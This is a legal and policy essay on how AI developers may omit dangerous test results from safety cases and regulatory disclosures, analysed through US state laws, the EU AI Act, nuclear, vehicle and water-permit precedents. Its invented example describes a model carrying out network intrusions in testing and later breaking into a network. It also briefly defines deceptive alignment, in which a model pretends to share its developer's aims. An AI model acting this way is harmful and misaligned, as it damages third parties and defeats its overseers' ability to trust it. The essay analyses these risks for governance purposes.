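| Kind of non-disclosure | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| False statement | It claims that the model cannot complete a network intrusion, although the model did so in 4 of 20 runs in March |
| Half-truth | It reports only that the model failed in all 10 runs of the May test |
| Breach of a duty to disclose | The licence application asks for every network-intrusion result, and the developer leaves the answer blank |
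| Permitted silence | It publishes a page about the languages the model supports, and no rule requires it to mention test results there |

The safety case signed on 1 May contains both a false statement and a half-truth. Writing instead that it "believes" the risk is acceptable would not necessarily protect the developer, even though an honest belief is hard to call false. In *Omnicare* (2015), another securities case, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if it omits important facts about what the speaker knew or how the speaker investigated the matter. A reader of "we believe the model is safe" would normally assume that the developer has no test result suggesting otherwise.

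A short caveat can turn a half-truth into a fair statement. OpenAI first published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and six days later expanded the discussion of how far its alignment tests could be trusted. It added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A bare report of 0 successes in 10 runs lacks this kind of qualification, though the change does not show that the original card was misleading.

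### When an omitted fact is material

Rules on misleading statements usually apply only to *material* facts, those important enough that they could have changed the decision of the person relying on the document. For investors, the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) is whether a reasonable shareholder would probably have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. For statements to officials, the Court asked in *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a citizenship case, whether a false statement had a natural tendency to influence the decision. A licence application can therefore be materially false even if the regulator would have granted the licence anyway.

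The March result is clearly material to a safety case based on inability. The developer's best reply is that the four successes were a fluke, or that the sample was too small to mean anything. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company made a similar argument about reports that its cold remedy had destroyed some users' sense of smell. The Supreme Court held that such reports can be material without being statistically significant, because doctors and regulators act on weaker evidence.

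The clean result in May does not cancel the bad one in March either. If the model was equally capable in both tests and its four successes fell at random among the 30 runs, all four would land among the 20 March runs about 18% of the time, so the two results are quite compatible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single demonstration of a capability as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. A developer with a policy like that would struggle to argue that four demonstrations were unimportant.

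Some alarming results are immaterial. If the simulated network had no defences and the engineer had put the password in the prompt, the model's success would be weak evidence that it could attack a real company. In *TSC Industries* the Court also worried that too low a threshold would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information. A safety report that lists thousands of failed and successful runs without explanation would do the same to its readers.

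### California's ban, clause by clause

SB 53's rule on statements, in subdivision (e) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, contains two bans and an exception. The first ban forbids any frontier developer, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk.

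The ban appears to cover statements in interviews and blog posts, since it is not limited to official reports. But it requires a statement, and the subdivision does not mention omissions. On the reasoning in *Macquarie*, a developer that says nothing about a hazard has not broken this ban. "Misleading" must cover something that "false" does not, most obviously half-truths. "Materially" most naturally applies to both words, so small inaccuracies do not count.

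The words "about catastrophic risk" probably exclude the most false statements from the ban. The definition sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal had directed the September intrusion step by step, a false claim about the model's ability to assist him might fall outside the ban, no matter how much damage he did.

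The second ban applies only to large developers' statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own safety framework. Suppose a large developer announces that it completed every cyber test in its framework when it had skipped one. The Attorney General could prosecute the developer for that statement without first showing that the skipped test would have revealed a catastrophic risk.

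Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. The subdivision does not specify who must prove these two conditions. A head of safety who sincerely believed that the model could not break into networks, but never looked in the shared results folder, acted in good faith and perhaps unreasonably. Applying the exception therefore again requires asking what a reasonable inquiry would have found.

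Subdivision (c) of the same section requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer may redact some material for reasons such as trade secrets or security. The good-faith exception applies only to subdivision (e), so it does not obviously excuse an incomplete summary. A large developer that honestly overlooked the March result might have a defence to the charge of misleading the public and still be liable for publishing a non-compliant report. No court appears to have tested that reading.

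The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only for large developers. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the section sets no penalty for it. The section does not specify whether repeating one half-truth in a report, a blog post and an interview counts as one violation or three.

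*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists ways legislators loosened the bill to answer opponents' concerns. They added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm, and let developers send assessments of internal-use risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

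According to the committee, legislators also folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". This change is less noticeable but may matter as much for omitted hazards. The narrower term makes it easier for a developer to argue that the law never covered a result like the one from March, which may point only to modest losses.

### Omissions in New York, Illinois and the EU

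New York's RAISE Act originally covered omissions, but the legislature later removed them. According to the National Law Review's summary, the earlier text barred developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that text. The new version, in the legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), uses the same two bans and exception as California's law.

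The replacement is weaker in some respects and stronger in others. The earlier text would have directly covered a developer that knowingly left the March result out of a document required by the Act. A prosecutor must now find a statement that the omission made misleading or show that the document failed to meet the Act's requirements. But the new text covers a careless half-truth if the carelessness was unreasonable, whereas the earlier text applied only if the developer knew what it was doing. The new text also extends beyond official documents to interviews and posts. The loss is clearer for penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators cut the maximums to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

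The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* follows the same pattern. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception and penalties that match New York's. Before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* had the same rule on statements as California and did not mention omissions, but it required large developers to hire an annual auditor from 2028 and give that auditor unredacted material. Such an auditor is much more likely than the public to notice when a published summary leaves something out.

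Another bill shows how drafters could have covered omissions expressly. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, as introduced, would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" in a certification to the Attorney General. That certification concerns an agreement the developer has entered into, so even this clause would not have required disclosure of the March result. If legislators applied the same words to a safety report, a prosecutor could rely on the missing fact alone, without having to find a sentence that it made misleading.

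The EU AI Act penalises incomplete information mainly when an authority has asked for it. Article 99 provides for fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small businesses), for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request from a national authority or approved assessment body. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying such information in reply to a formal request.

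If the AI Office asked the developer for all its network-intrusion results and received only those from May, the answer would be incomplete even if every figure was right. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far above anything in the American state laws. The value of the European rule depends on officials knowing what to ask for. If the AI Office never asked for the results, this ground for a fine would not apply, and the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken some other duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

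### A fault at a nuclear site and Britain's vehicle offences

Licensing regimes for physical dangers can punish silence much more harshly. In *Virginia Electric and Power Co. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), a federal appeals court considered what the company had told the regulator about a geological fault at its North Anna site in Virginia. The Commission had imposed civil penalties for "material false statements", a phrase from the Atomic Energy Act. The company argued that the phrase covered only things it had asserted, and only if it knew they were false.

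The Fourth Circuit rejected both arguments. It agreed with the Commission that leaving out material information could count as a material false statement, and that the Commission did not have to prove an intent to deceive. Its reasoning relied on the fact that, in nuclear licensing, the regulator judges the safety of a site largely from information the applicant collects. A missing fact can therefore distort the regulator's decision as badly as a false one, whatever the applicant's motive. The Commission later wrote the principle into its regulations, which require information from applicants and licensees to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

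Under that approach, the developer in the invented example would have made a material false statement to its regulator in its licence application, even if nobody involved in the application had heard of the March test. The case would be a strong precedent for a future AI licensing statute with similar wording, because an AI regulator would depend on the developer's tests in much the same way. It is a weak guide to SB 53, because no Californian official relies on a transparency report to grant permission, and the good-faith exception would make little sense if honest omissions counted as violations.

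Sections 24 to 26 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 explicitly make it a crime for companies in the self-driving scheme to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information they are required to provide. A more serious offence applies if death or serious injury follows, and individuals as well as companies can be prosecuted. Prosecutors therefore do not have to persuade a court that a "statement" can include silence, which the American nuclear regulator had to do.

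The British approach is also more lenient towards honest mistakes than the nuclear case. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, whose 2022 report proposed the offences, recommended a defence for a company that took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A developer with a reliable system for collecting test results might therefore escape conviction if one engineer kept the March result to herself, but a developer with no system would not. For the aggravated offence, the Commissions wanted the withheld information to concern an increased risk of the type of incident that then occurred. The March result and the September intrusion would probably meet that requirement, whereas a concealed weakness in the model's handling of medical questions would not.

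Criminal penalties are easier to justify for vehicles, where the authority decides whether a particular car may drive itself on public roads and can specify the safety information it needs. Applying the same offence to a general-purpose model would require a much clearer list of what the developer must disclose. Without one, staff could be prosecuted for misjudging which of thousands of results an official might have wanted.

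### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The clearest public dispute over omissions under SB 53 began on 14 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of violating the law at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May as its safety framework under SB 53, sets out risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September).

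OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it told Fortune remained the foundation of its work on the most serious risks. Under that policy it gave Astra the highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical", so readers were warned about the risk of cyberattacks. The Midas Project's stronger point concerns loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. According to the group, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk, so the older ratings could not cover it.

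Both sides can cite the wording of the new framework. OpenAI commits to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no table of tiers for it, and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too. These qualifications make it hard to read the framework as a firm promise to publish four numbers for every model. But OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it documents the results in the transparency reports that SB 53 requires.

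The legal complaint depends on whether OpenAI assigned tiers. If it did so without disclosing them, the complaint is that it breached its duty to disclose, because a tier looks very much like the "result" of an assessment. OpenAI could answer that its published ratings already summarised the results in other terms. If it never assigned tiers, the better complaint is that it failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 treats as a separate violation. OpenAI's defence would be that tiers were not appropriate or practicable for these models. Neither complaint requires proof that OpenAI made a false or misleading statement.

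An earlier dispute shows how vague wording can protect a company. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the model's cyber rating should have triggered. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the release as evading the rules. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the policy, although it also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the policy required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. When a commitment has two plausible meanings, a company can usually defend its claim to have kept it by citing the meaning it satisfied, and the good-faith exception may protect the company even if a court prefers the other meaning.

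### The incentive to say less

Punishing misleading statements can encourage companies to make fewer statements. A safety researcher who discusses catastrophic risk in an interview might leave out a qualification and expose the company to a penalty, so lawyers might well advise staff to stop talking about the subject. SB 53 does not require interviews or blog posts, so the public would lose informal warnings that are often franker than official reports.

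The objection is much weaker for large developers' release reports. These developers have to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the maximum penalty is the same for an incomplete report as for a misleading one, so leaving results out doesn't reduce the maximum penalty they face. The good-faith exception also protects researchers who make reasonable mistakes. Companies already had commercial reasons to avoid discussing disasters their products might cause, and the new rule may add little to those reasons. There is no good evidence yet on whether developers have said less about these risks since SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

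Smaller frontier developers have more to gain from silence, since they must publish only basic facts about a model and need not summarise its risks. But the statute does not penalise them for false statements, so fear of a penalty gives them little reason to stay silent. Extending the penalty to them without extending the duty to publish results would strengthen the objection that penalties encourage silence.

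Large developers can also reduce what they have to disclose by promising less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Critics can check much less when a developer promises only a "holistic" judgement than when its framework sets out detailed tiers. OpenAI could respond to the allegation by publishing the missing tiers or by removing the tiers from its framework. SB 53 would allow the removal if OpenAI published the new version and a justification within 30 days, provided that the framework still described how the company sets and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

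## What an omitted hazard does to a safety case

Breaking a disclosure rule and having a bad safety argument are separate failings. A developer can withhold a test result that the law required it to publish and still have a sound case for release, or obey every disclosure rule while relying on an argument that no longer works. To find out how the March result affects the safety case in the invented example, a reviewer has to check which steps of the argument depended on there being no such result.

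### The argument, premise by premise

At its simplest, a safety case runs like this:

1. These are all the relevant hazards.
2. Each of them is either absent or under control.
3. Therefore the system is safe enough for its stated use.

Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check whether the claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, and whether the evidence supports each claim. The argument above passes the first check, provided that the small residual risks from each hazard do not add up to a large one. An omitted hazard usually weakens the claims and their evidence.

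Suppose the developer's case had covered only biological weapons and loss of control, and omitted network intrusion. The March result would show that the list of hazards was incomplete. Everything in the case about biological weapons could still be right, but the conclusion would be unsupported, because the case would contain no evidence about a hazard recorded in the developer's own files.

The safety case signed on 1 May has a different fault. It covers network intrusion but claims that the model cannot carry it out, and the March result contradicts that claim. This fault is easier to correct because the reviewer can point to the sentence that has to change. When a safety case omits a hazard, the reviewer also has to wonder what else it leaves out.

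Sometimes a safety case's conclusion still holds despite the omitted hazard. Suppose the developer supplies the model only inside a sealed test network, and the case includes good evidence that nothing the model does there can reach the outside world. The model may then be safe enough for that use even though it can break into computers. But the reviewer has to check that the safeguard doesn't depend on the same mistake. If engineers judged the seal adequate because they thought the model couldn't break into anything, the March result weakens the evidence for the seal too.

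A failed argument means that the developer has not shown the model to be safe enough, as a safety case must, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

### Claims to have found every hazard

A single omitted hazard disproves the claim that a hazard list is complete, and no search can fully prove that claim. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines how five AI developers handled this problem in safety frameworks published between December 2023 and early 2025. It contrasts the claim to have addressed "all the important pathways" to catastrophe with the claim to have addressed "all the pathways we know of". It argues that the first, stronger claim would be valuable if true, but that the developers' evidence does not support it.

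Their clearest example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, since rewritten. Anthropic promised a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that carried substantial risk, yet it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough. Anthropic at least announced this exclusion, so readers could allow for it, whereas nobody outside the developer in the invented example could do the same for the March result.

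Claiming only to have listed every hazard it knows of would not help a developer that left out a documented one. That claim would still be true if the missing hazard were one nobody had found, but omitting a documented hazard may well make it false, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's. This weaker claim also supports the conclusion that the system is "safe enough" only if the hazards nobody has found add little risk.

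Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify that remaining risk, even if the number is a guess, and to revise it as they learn more. But a guessed number can look more precise than it is. A reviewer might learn more from an account of the search, including who looked, which files they opened and which findings they had not expected.

Collman and colleagues say that petroleum companies often class a risk as "Unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if somebody there knew about it. The risk becomes "Known" only when staff have formally documented it and managers have either signed it off or adopted a plan to reduce it. By that definition, the March result was probably still unknown on 1 May, although an engineer had written it down. The definition helps safety managers find gaps, but it would be a poor legal test of knowledge.

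### Defeaters and how to record them

A *defeater* is a fact or doubt that, unless it is answered, breaks a step in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is good.

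The March result can be all three. It rebuts the claim that the model cannot break into a network. It undermines the May test if the May evaluator lacked the tools the engineer used in March. It undercuts the step from "failed ten times" to "cannot", because the model failed in 16 of the March runs and succeeded in the other four.

A reviewer can record a defeater as open, resolved or accepted. It is open until somebody answers it, and resolved once somebody has refuted it with evidence or changed the case so that it no longer applies. It is accepted if the doubt remains and a person with the authority to do so agrees to tolerate it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this person the "risk owner", a term from safety engineering. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete, and its main claim unsupported,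 until every potential defeater has been dismissed or accepted as a residual doubt.

The table below shows the invented example on the day a reviewer finds the March file. Its columns come from a defeater table in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Severity means the damage to the argument if the defeater stands.

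| No. | Category | Target | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebutting | Claim that the model cannot complete a network intrusion | It did so in 4 of 20 runs on 3 March | Open | High |
| 2 | Undermining | May test, with 0 successes in 10 runs | The evaluator may have lacked the tools used in March | Open | High |
| 3 | Undermining | Evidence that the list of hazards is complete | The authors never searched the shared results folder | Open | High |
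| 4 | Undercutting | Step from the May test to safety for the next year | Prompting methods may improve faster than the case allows | Accepted by the head of safety, who will review it in three months | Moderate |
| 5 | Undermining | Scoring of the May test | Only one person had scored the runs | Resolved, because a second scorer agreed | Low |

The head of safety can accept the doubt about future prompting because it is only a doubt, but she has to refute the March result or change the claim. Otherwise, the safety case would include a claim that the model cannot do something it has already done four times.

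The reasons for each entry also need recording, especially when someone dismisses a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form with fields for the rationale, assumptions and severity, so that later reviewers can check the reasoning. Suppose the head of safety had found the March result in April and dismissed it as a fluke. A dated note of her reasons would let a reviewer reopen the question. Without it, the reviewer could not tell that anyone had considered the result. The paper also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably easy doubts that authors list in order to refute them.

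Engineers have long recorded hazards in a *hazard log*, a dated list of every identified hazard, its evidence and its status. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires staff to keep the log up to date throughout a project and to record what they decided, when and why.

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they are less likely to notice its flaws. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, recommends a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail. One of its methods is the *countercase*, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. A colleague assigned to argue that the model can break into networks would have looked for successful runs, and could have found the March result before anyone signed the case.

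### What ten failed runs can show

The May test's ten failures in ten runs give only limited support for the word "cannot". If the runs are independent and the model succeeds in each with probability *p*, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)^10. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.26. At that confidence level, the May test cannot rule out a success rate of up to 26%, and the 20% rate seen in March is well within that range.

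To bring the upper bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 runs without a success. Even 1% may be too high for an inability argument, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Pooling the March and May tests gives 4 successes in 30 runs, or about 13%. The upper bound rises only slightly, from 26% to about 28%. The lower bound matters more to an inability argument. The May result alone is compatible with a rate of zero, but the pooled results make any rate below about 5% implausible by the same standard.

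Pooling makes sense only if the two tests used the same version of the model, the same tools and prompts, equally difficult networks and the same definition of success. If the engineer connected extra software in March and the evaluator did not in May, the 13% figure describes neither setting. The reviewer should then keep the results separate and ask which test better matches what users could do after release. If users can connect similar software themselves, the March test is the better guide.

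Selective reporting can do more harm than a small sample. Suppose the true success rate is 20% and a developer runs five tests of ten runs each. The chance that at least one test shows no successes is about 43%. If the developer publishes only that test, the 26% upper bound from ten runs without a success is no longer reliable, because it assumes the test would have been published whatever its result.

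In one respect, concealment damages a safety case more than honest ignorance does. If the authors knew about March and chose to report only May, a reviewer has reason to distrust the other results they selected, including those on biological weapons.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot duct. The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

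The executive summary, which a training firm republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures at each stage. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence's project team then assessed the outstanding hazards and wrongly rated H73 as "Tolerable".

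The fatal hazard, H73, was on the list. The safety case failed because it claimed that each hazard was under control. In 2004 nobody had assessed H73 properly, so that claim lacked support. Once the project team rated H73 as tolerable, the case contained a false claim instead of an unsupported one. A reviewer who counted only open entries would have thought the case had improved.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. AI developers could make a similar assumption if a series of earlier models has caused no disaster. The comparison with AI works best for hazards like the March result, which a reviewer could find by reading the files, and less well for hazards that no existing test would reveal.

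In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) endorsed the view that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is needed. He also repeated a warning from the engineer Tim Kelly about safety cases that claim "all identified hazards" have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log. The developer in the invented example could have made that claim on 1 May, and it might have been literally true if nobody had entered the March result in the log.

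The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they are about managing risk and do not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases.

### Starting from capabilities or from hazards

Feakins and colleagues argue that the literature on safety cases for frontier AI wrongly starts from a few dangerous capabilities and relies mainly on tests of the finished model. In older industries, engineers first describe the system and its surroundings and identify hazards, meaning potential sources of harm. They then assess and reduce the risks throughout the system's life, from early design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and not just because they did not crash in testing.

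Where a developer starts its safety case affects which results end up in it. A developer that starts from capabilities picks a red line and a test for it, and may see no reason to include a result from another test. If it started from the hazard of network intrusion, it would ask who might attempt an intrusion, with what tools and against what defences. An engineer's successful runs with a particular set of tools would be relevant to those questions.

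Starting from capabilities has an advantage for general-purpose models, for which Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. If a model cannot break into a network, the developer can rule out every scenario that requires it to do so, including those nobody has imagined. But if the claim of inability is false, none of those scenarios has been ruled out.

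The critique also overstates the contrast somewhat. The evidence in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch includes a risk identification report, with its method and external verification. Feakins and colleagues' own worked example examines only two hazardous events to support the claim that a system will not have a catastrophic impact. These are *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example, which draws on existing sketches of AI safety cases, shows how to organise controls for known hazards but not how to find missing ones.

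They also point out that any method would have to decide whether a flaw in a model's goals that causes only minor damage is already a hazard, or becomes one only when it could cost billions of dollars. Under a high threshold, authors could call their list complete while leaving out small, early signs of a serious danger. The March result could be such a sign, since a model that breaks into a poorly defended network today may be able to break into a better-defended one after an upgrade.

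Using the two approaches together would make sense. A hazard analysis can determine which capabilities to test, and the developer can then log every result that bears on a hazard, including results from unplanned tests.

### Narrower scopes

A shorter list of hazards is easier to complete. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, as models become more capable, developers may need to write safety cases for specific applications instead of general release. Suppose the developer offers its model only as a customer-service assistant that reads help pages and cannot run code. If the March successes depended on software tools the assistant lacks, they are weak evidence of what this product can do. The drawback is that other customers lose harmless or valuable uses of the model.

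The developer also has to enforce the scope. Buhl and colleagues point out that the safety case may need to explain how the developer will prevent other uses. If the developer releases the model to everyone, writing that network intrusion is "out of scope" shortens the list of hazards but doesn't make anyone safer.

The March result still belongs in the narrower case, because it is the reason for withholding the tools. If the case omits it, a later product team could add the tools at a customer's request without realising that the safety argument depended on their absence.

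### When to withdraw, amend or annotate the case

Buhl and colleagues say developers should update a safety case at regular intervals or when something important changes, such as the discovery of a new way around the model's safeguards. How much of the case must change depends on the role the omitted fact plays in it. The test proposed here is to add the fact to the case and check whether the conclusion still has enough support. This test is inferred from the structure of the argument and does not come from an AI standard.

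The developer should withdraw the case if its conclusion no longer has enough support. In the invented example, the developer should withdraw it unless they can refute the March result, because the claim about intrusion rests on ten runs in May and the case describes no other safeguard. The developer may be able to write a new case based on access restrictions or monitoring. Reviewers should assess that case from the beginning, since it would make a new argument rather than correct the old one.

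An amendment is enough if the conclusion still holds but a claim, a safeguard or the scope has to change. With the sealed test network, the developer would replace "the model cannot break into computers" with a description of what happened in March, and retest the seal on the assumption that the model can. If the hazard had been missing from the list altogether, the developer would also need to repeat its search for hazards.

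An annotation is enough if every claim in the case remains true and well supported as written. Suppose a check of the original recordings proved that the engineer's script had counted four failed runs as successes. The reviewer should then record the result, the error and the proof, and mark the defeater as resolved. The result might still have been legally material on 1 May, when nobody had explained it.

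Developers also need a rule for the period before anyone knows which of these applies. If they had to deal with every defeater, any doubt, however trivial, would make a case incomplete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes that developers investigate the most significant defeaters first. They could reasonably go further and stop relying on the case while a defeater that would invalidate its main conclusion remains unresolved. Some developers would lose time to false alarms, but the first step for the March result, checking which model version and tools the engineer used, should be quick if she kept proper records. Whether the developer may legally keep the model on the market in the meantime depends on the terms of its permission to deploy.

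## Whether a deployment licence covers a hazard left out of the application

In the invented example, the regulator licensed the model on 1 June without having seen the March result, and the model broke into a network on 1 September. The developer will naturally point to its licence. No court appears to have decided whether permission to deploy an AI system covers a hazard missing from the application. Courts and legislators have faced the same problem in other fields, and their answers suggest three rules that an AI licensing statute could adopt:

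- Under a *whole-product rule*, the licence covers the model with everything it can do, including things the regulator never heard about.
- Under a *disclosed-hazard rule*, the licence covers only hazards that the developer disclosed or that the regulator otherwise had in mind.
- Under a *permission-only rule*, the licence makes deployment lawful until the regulator intervenes, but gives the developer no immunity from claims for harm.

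### The whole-product rule

Developers can argue that a licence should cover hazards left out of the application, because a company that spends billions of dollars relying on a licence needs to know that it will hold. Every large developer has some test result that no application mentioned, and if any such omission could remove the protection, the licence would fail just when its holder needed it. Developers can also argue that the regulator could have asked more questions or run its own tests.

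The argument is most persuasive when officials have examined the product closely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full federal approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Congress had written that protection into the medical device statute, and an AI statute would have to include a similar provision.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of a bill that would have let private organisations chosen by the Attorney General certify AI models. A developer sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a defence if its model was certified at the time of the injury, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The certifiers would have had to plan how to get developers to disclose detected risks, but the defence, as the committee describes it,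 did not depend on whether the developer had disclosed them.

If a certifier had approved the model in the invented example, the company whose network it damaged would have had to allege intentional misconduct. An engineer forgetting a file would not have met that standard, but deliberately hiding the March result might have. The developer could still have replied that it meant to mislead the certifier, not to damage anyone's network. Decertifying the model in October would not have helped the company, because the defence depended on whether the model was certified on 1 September.

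The committee warned that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and makes injured people absorb losses they did not cause. When the only evidence of an omitted hazard is in the developer's own files, it is a weak argument that the regulator could have asked about it. A developer that expects to lose the licence if it discloses a hazard would also do better under this rule by keeping quiet.

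### The disclosed-hazard rule in American water law

It makes sense to limit a deployment licence to the risks the regulator weighed, since a regulator cannot weigh a risk it does not know about. The limit also gives developers a reason to disclose hazards, because the licence protects them only for those they report and the regulator accepts. American courts have applied a similar rule to water pollution since 2001.

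The Clean Water Act forbids discharging pollutants into protected waters without a permit. Under its *permit shield*, a holder that complies with its permit counts as complying with the Act's main requirements, so neither the government nor citizens' groups can sue to enforce them. Permits set limits for only some pollutants, and three appeals cases concern pollutants for which the permit set no limit.

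In the first, a county treatment plant in Maryland discharged warm water into a stream called Piney Run. Its permit did not list heat. As Judge King's opinion in *Piney Preservation Assoc v. Comm's of Carroll County* explains, the trial court held the county liable because the permit had not expressly authorised heat. The Fourth Circuit set that decision aside. According to ELR's *Piney Run Preservation Ass'n v. County Comm'rs of Carroll County, Md* (2001), a case summary from a legal publisher, the shield applies if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

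1. Did the holder comply with the permit's express terms?
2. Did it make the disclosures that the Act requires?
3. Was the discharge within the permitting authority's "reasonable contemplation" when it granted the permit?

The second case concerned discharges from a surface coal mine in Virginia of selenium, an element that can harm aquatic life. A & G Coal, which had not disclosed selenium when it applied for its permit, lost the case. According to the Western District of Virginia's *Southern Appalachian Mountain Stewards et al v. A & G Coal Corporation*, the company in effect argued at trial for a whole-product rule, under which it could discharge selenium freely because it had a valid permit that did not mention selenium.

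On appeal, in *Southern Appalachian Mountain v. A & G Coal Corporation* (2014), the Fourth Circuit also considered the company's claim that it had disclosed every pollutant it knew or had reason to believe was present. Judge Wilkinson, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the permit shield did not protect the company. Applicants must declare whether they believe each listed pollutant is present or absent (National Law Review, 2014), so leaving out selenium was a failure to disclose even if the company did not know it was there. The court said that the industry's arguments would "tear a large hole" in the Clean Water Act, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals Narrows Clean Water Act Permit Shield*.

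The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result on selenium a few months later. ICG Hazard ran a surface mine in Kentucky under a general permit, which sets the same terms for many mines. The permit set no limit for selenium but acknowledged that mines might discharge it, and the state agency required one selenium sample in five years (Justia, *Sierra Club v. ICG Hazard, LLC, No. 13-5086 (6th Cir. 2015)*, 2015). Later samples exceeded the state's standard. The court upheld the shield by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gibbons (*Sierra Club v. ICG Hazard*, 2015). The law blog Gravel2Gavel reports that the agency had known the mines might discharge selenium.

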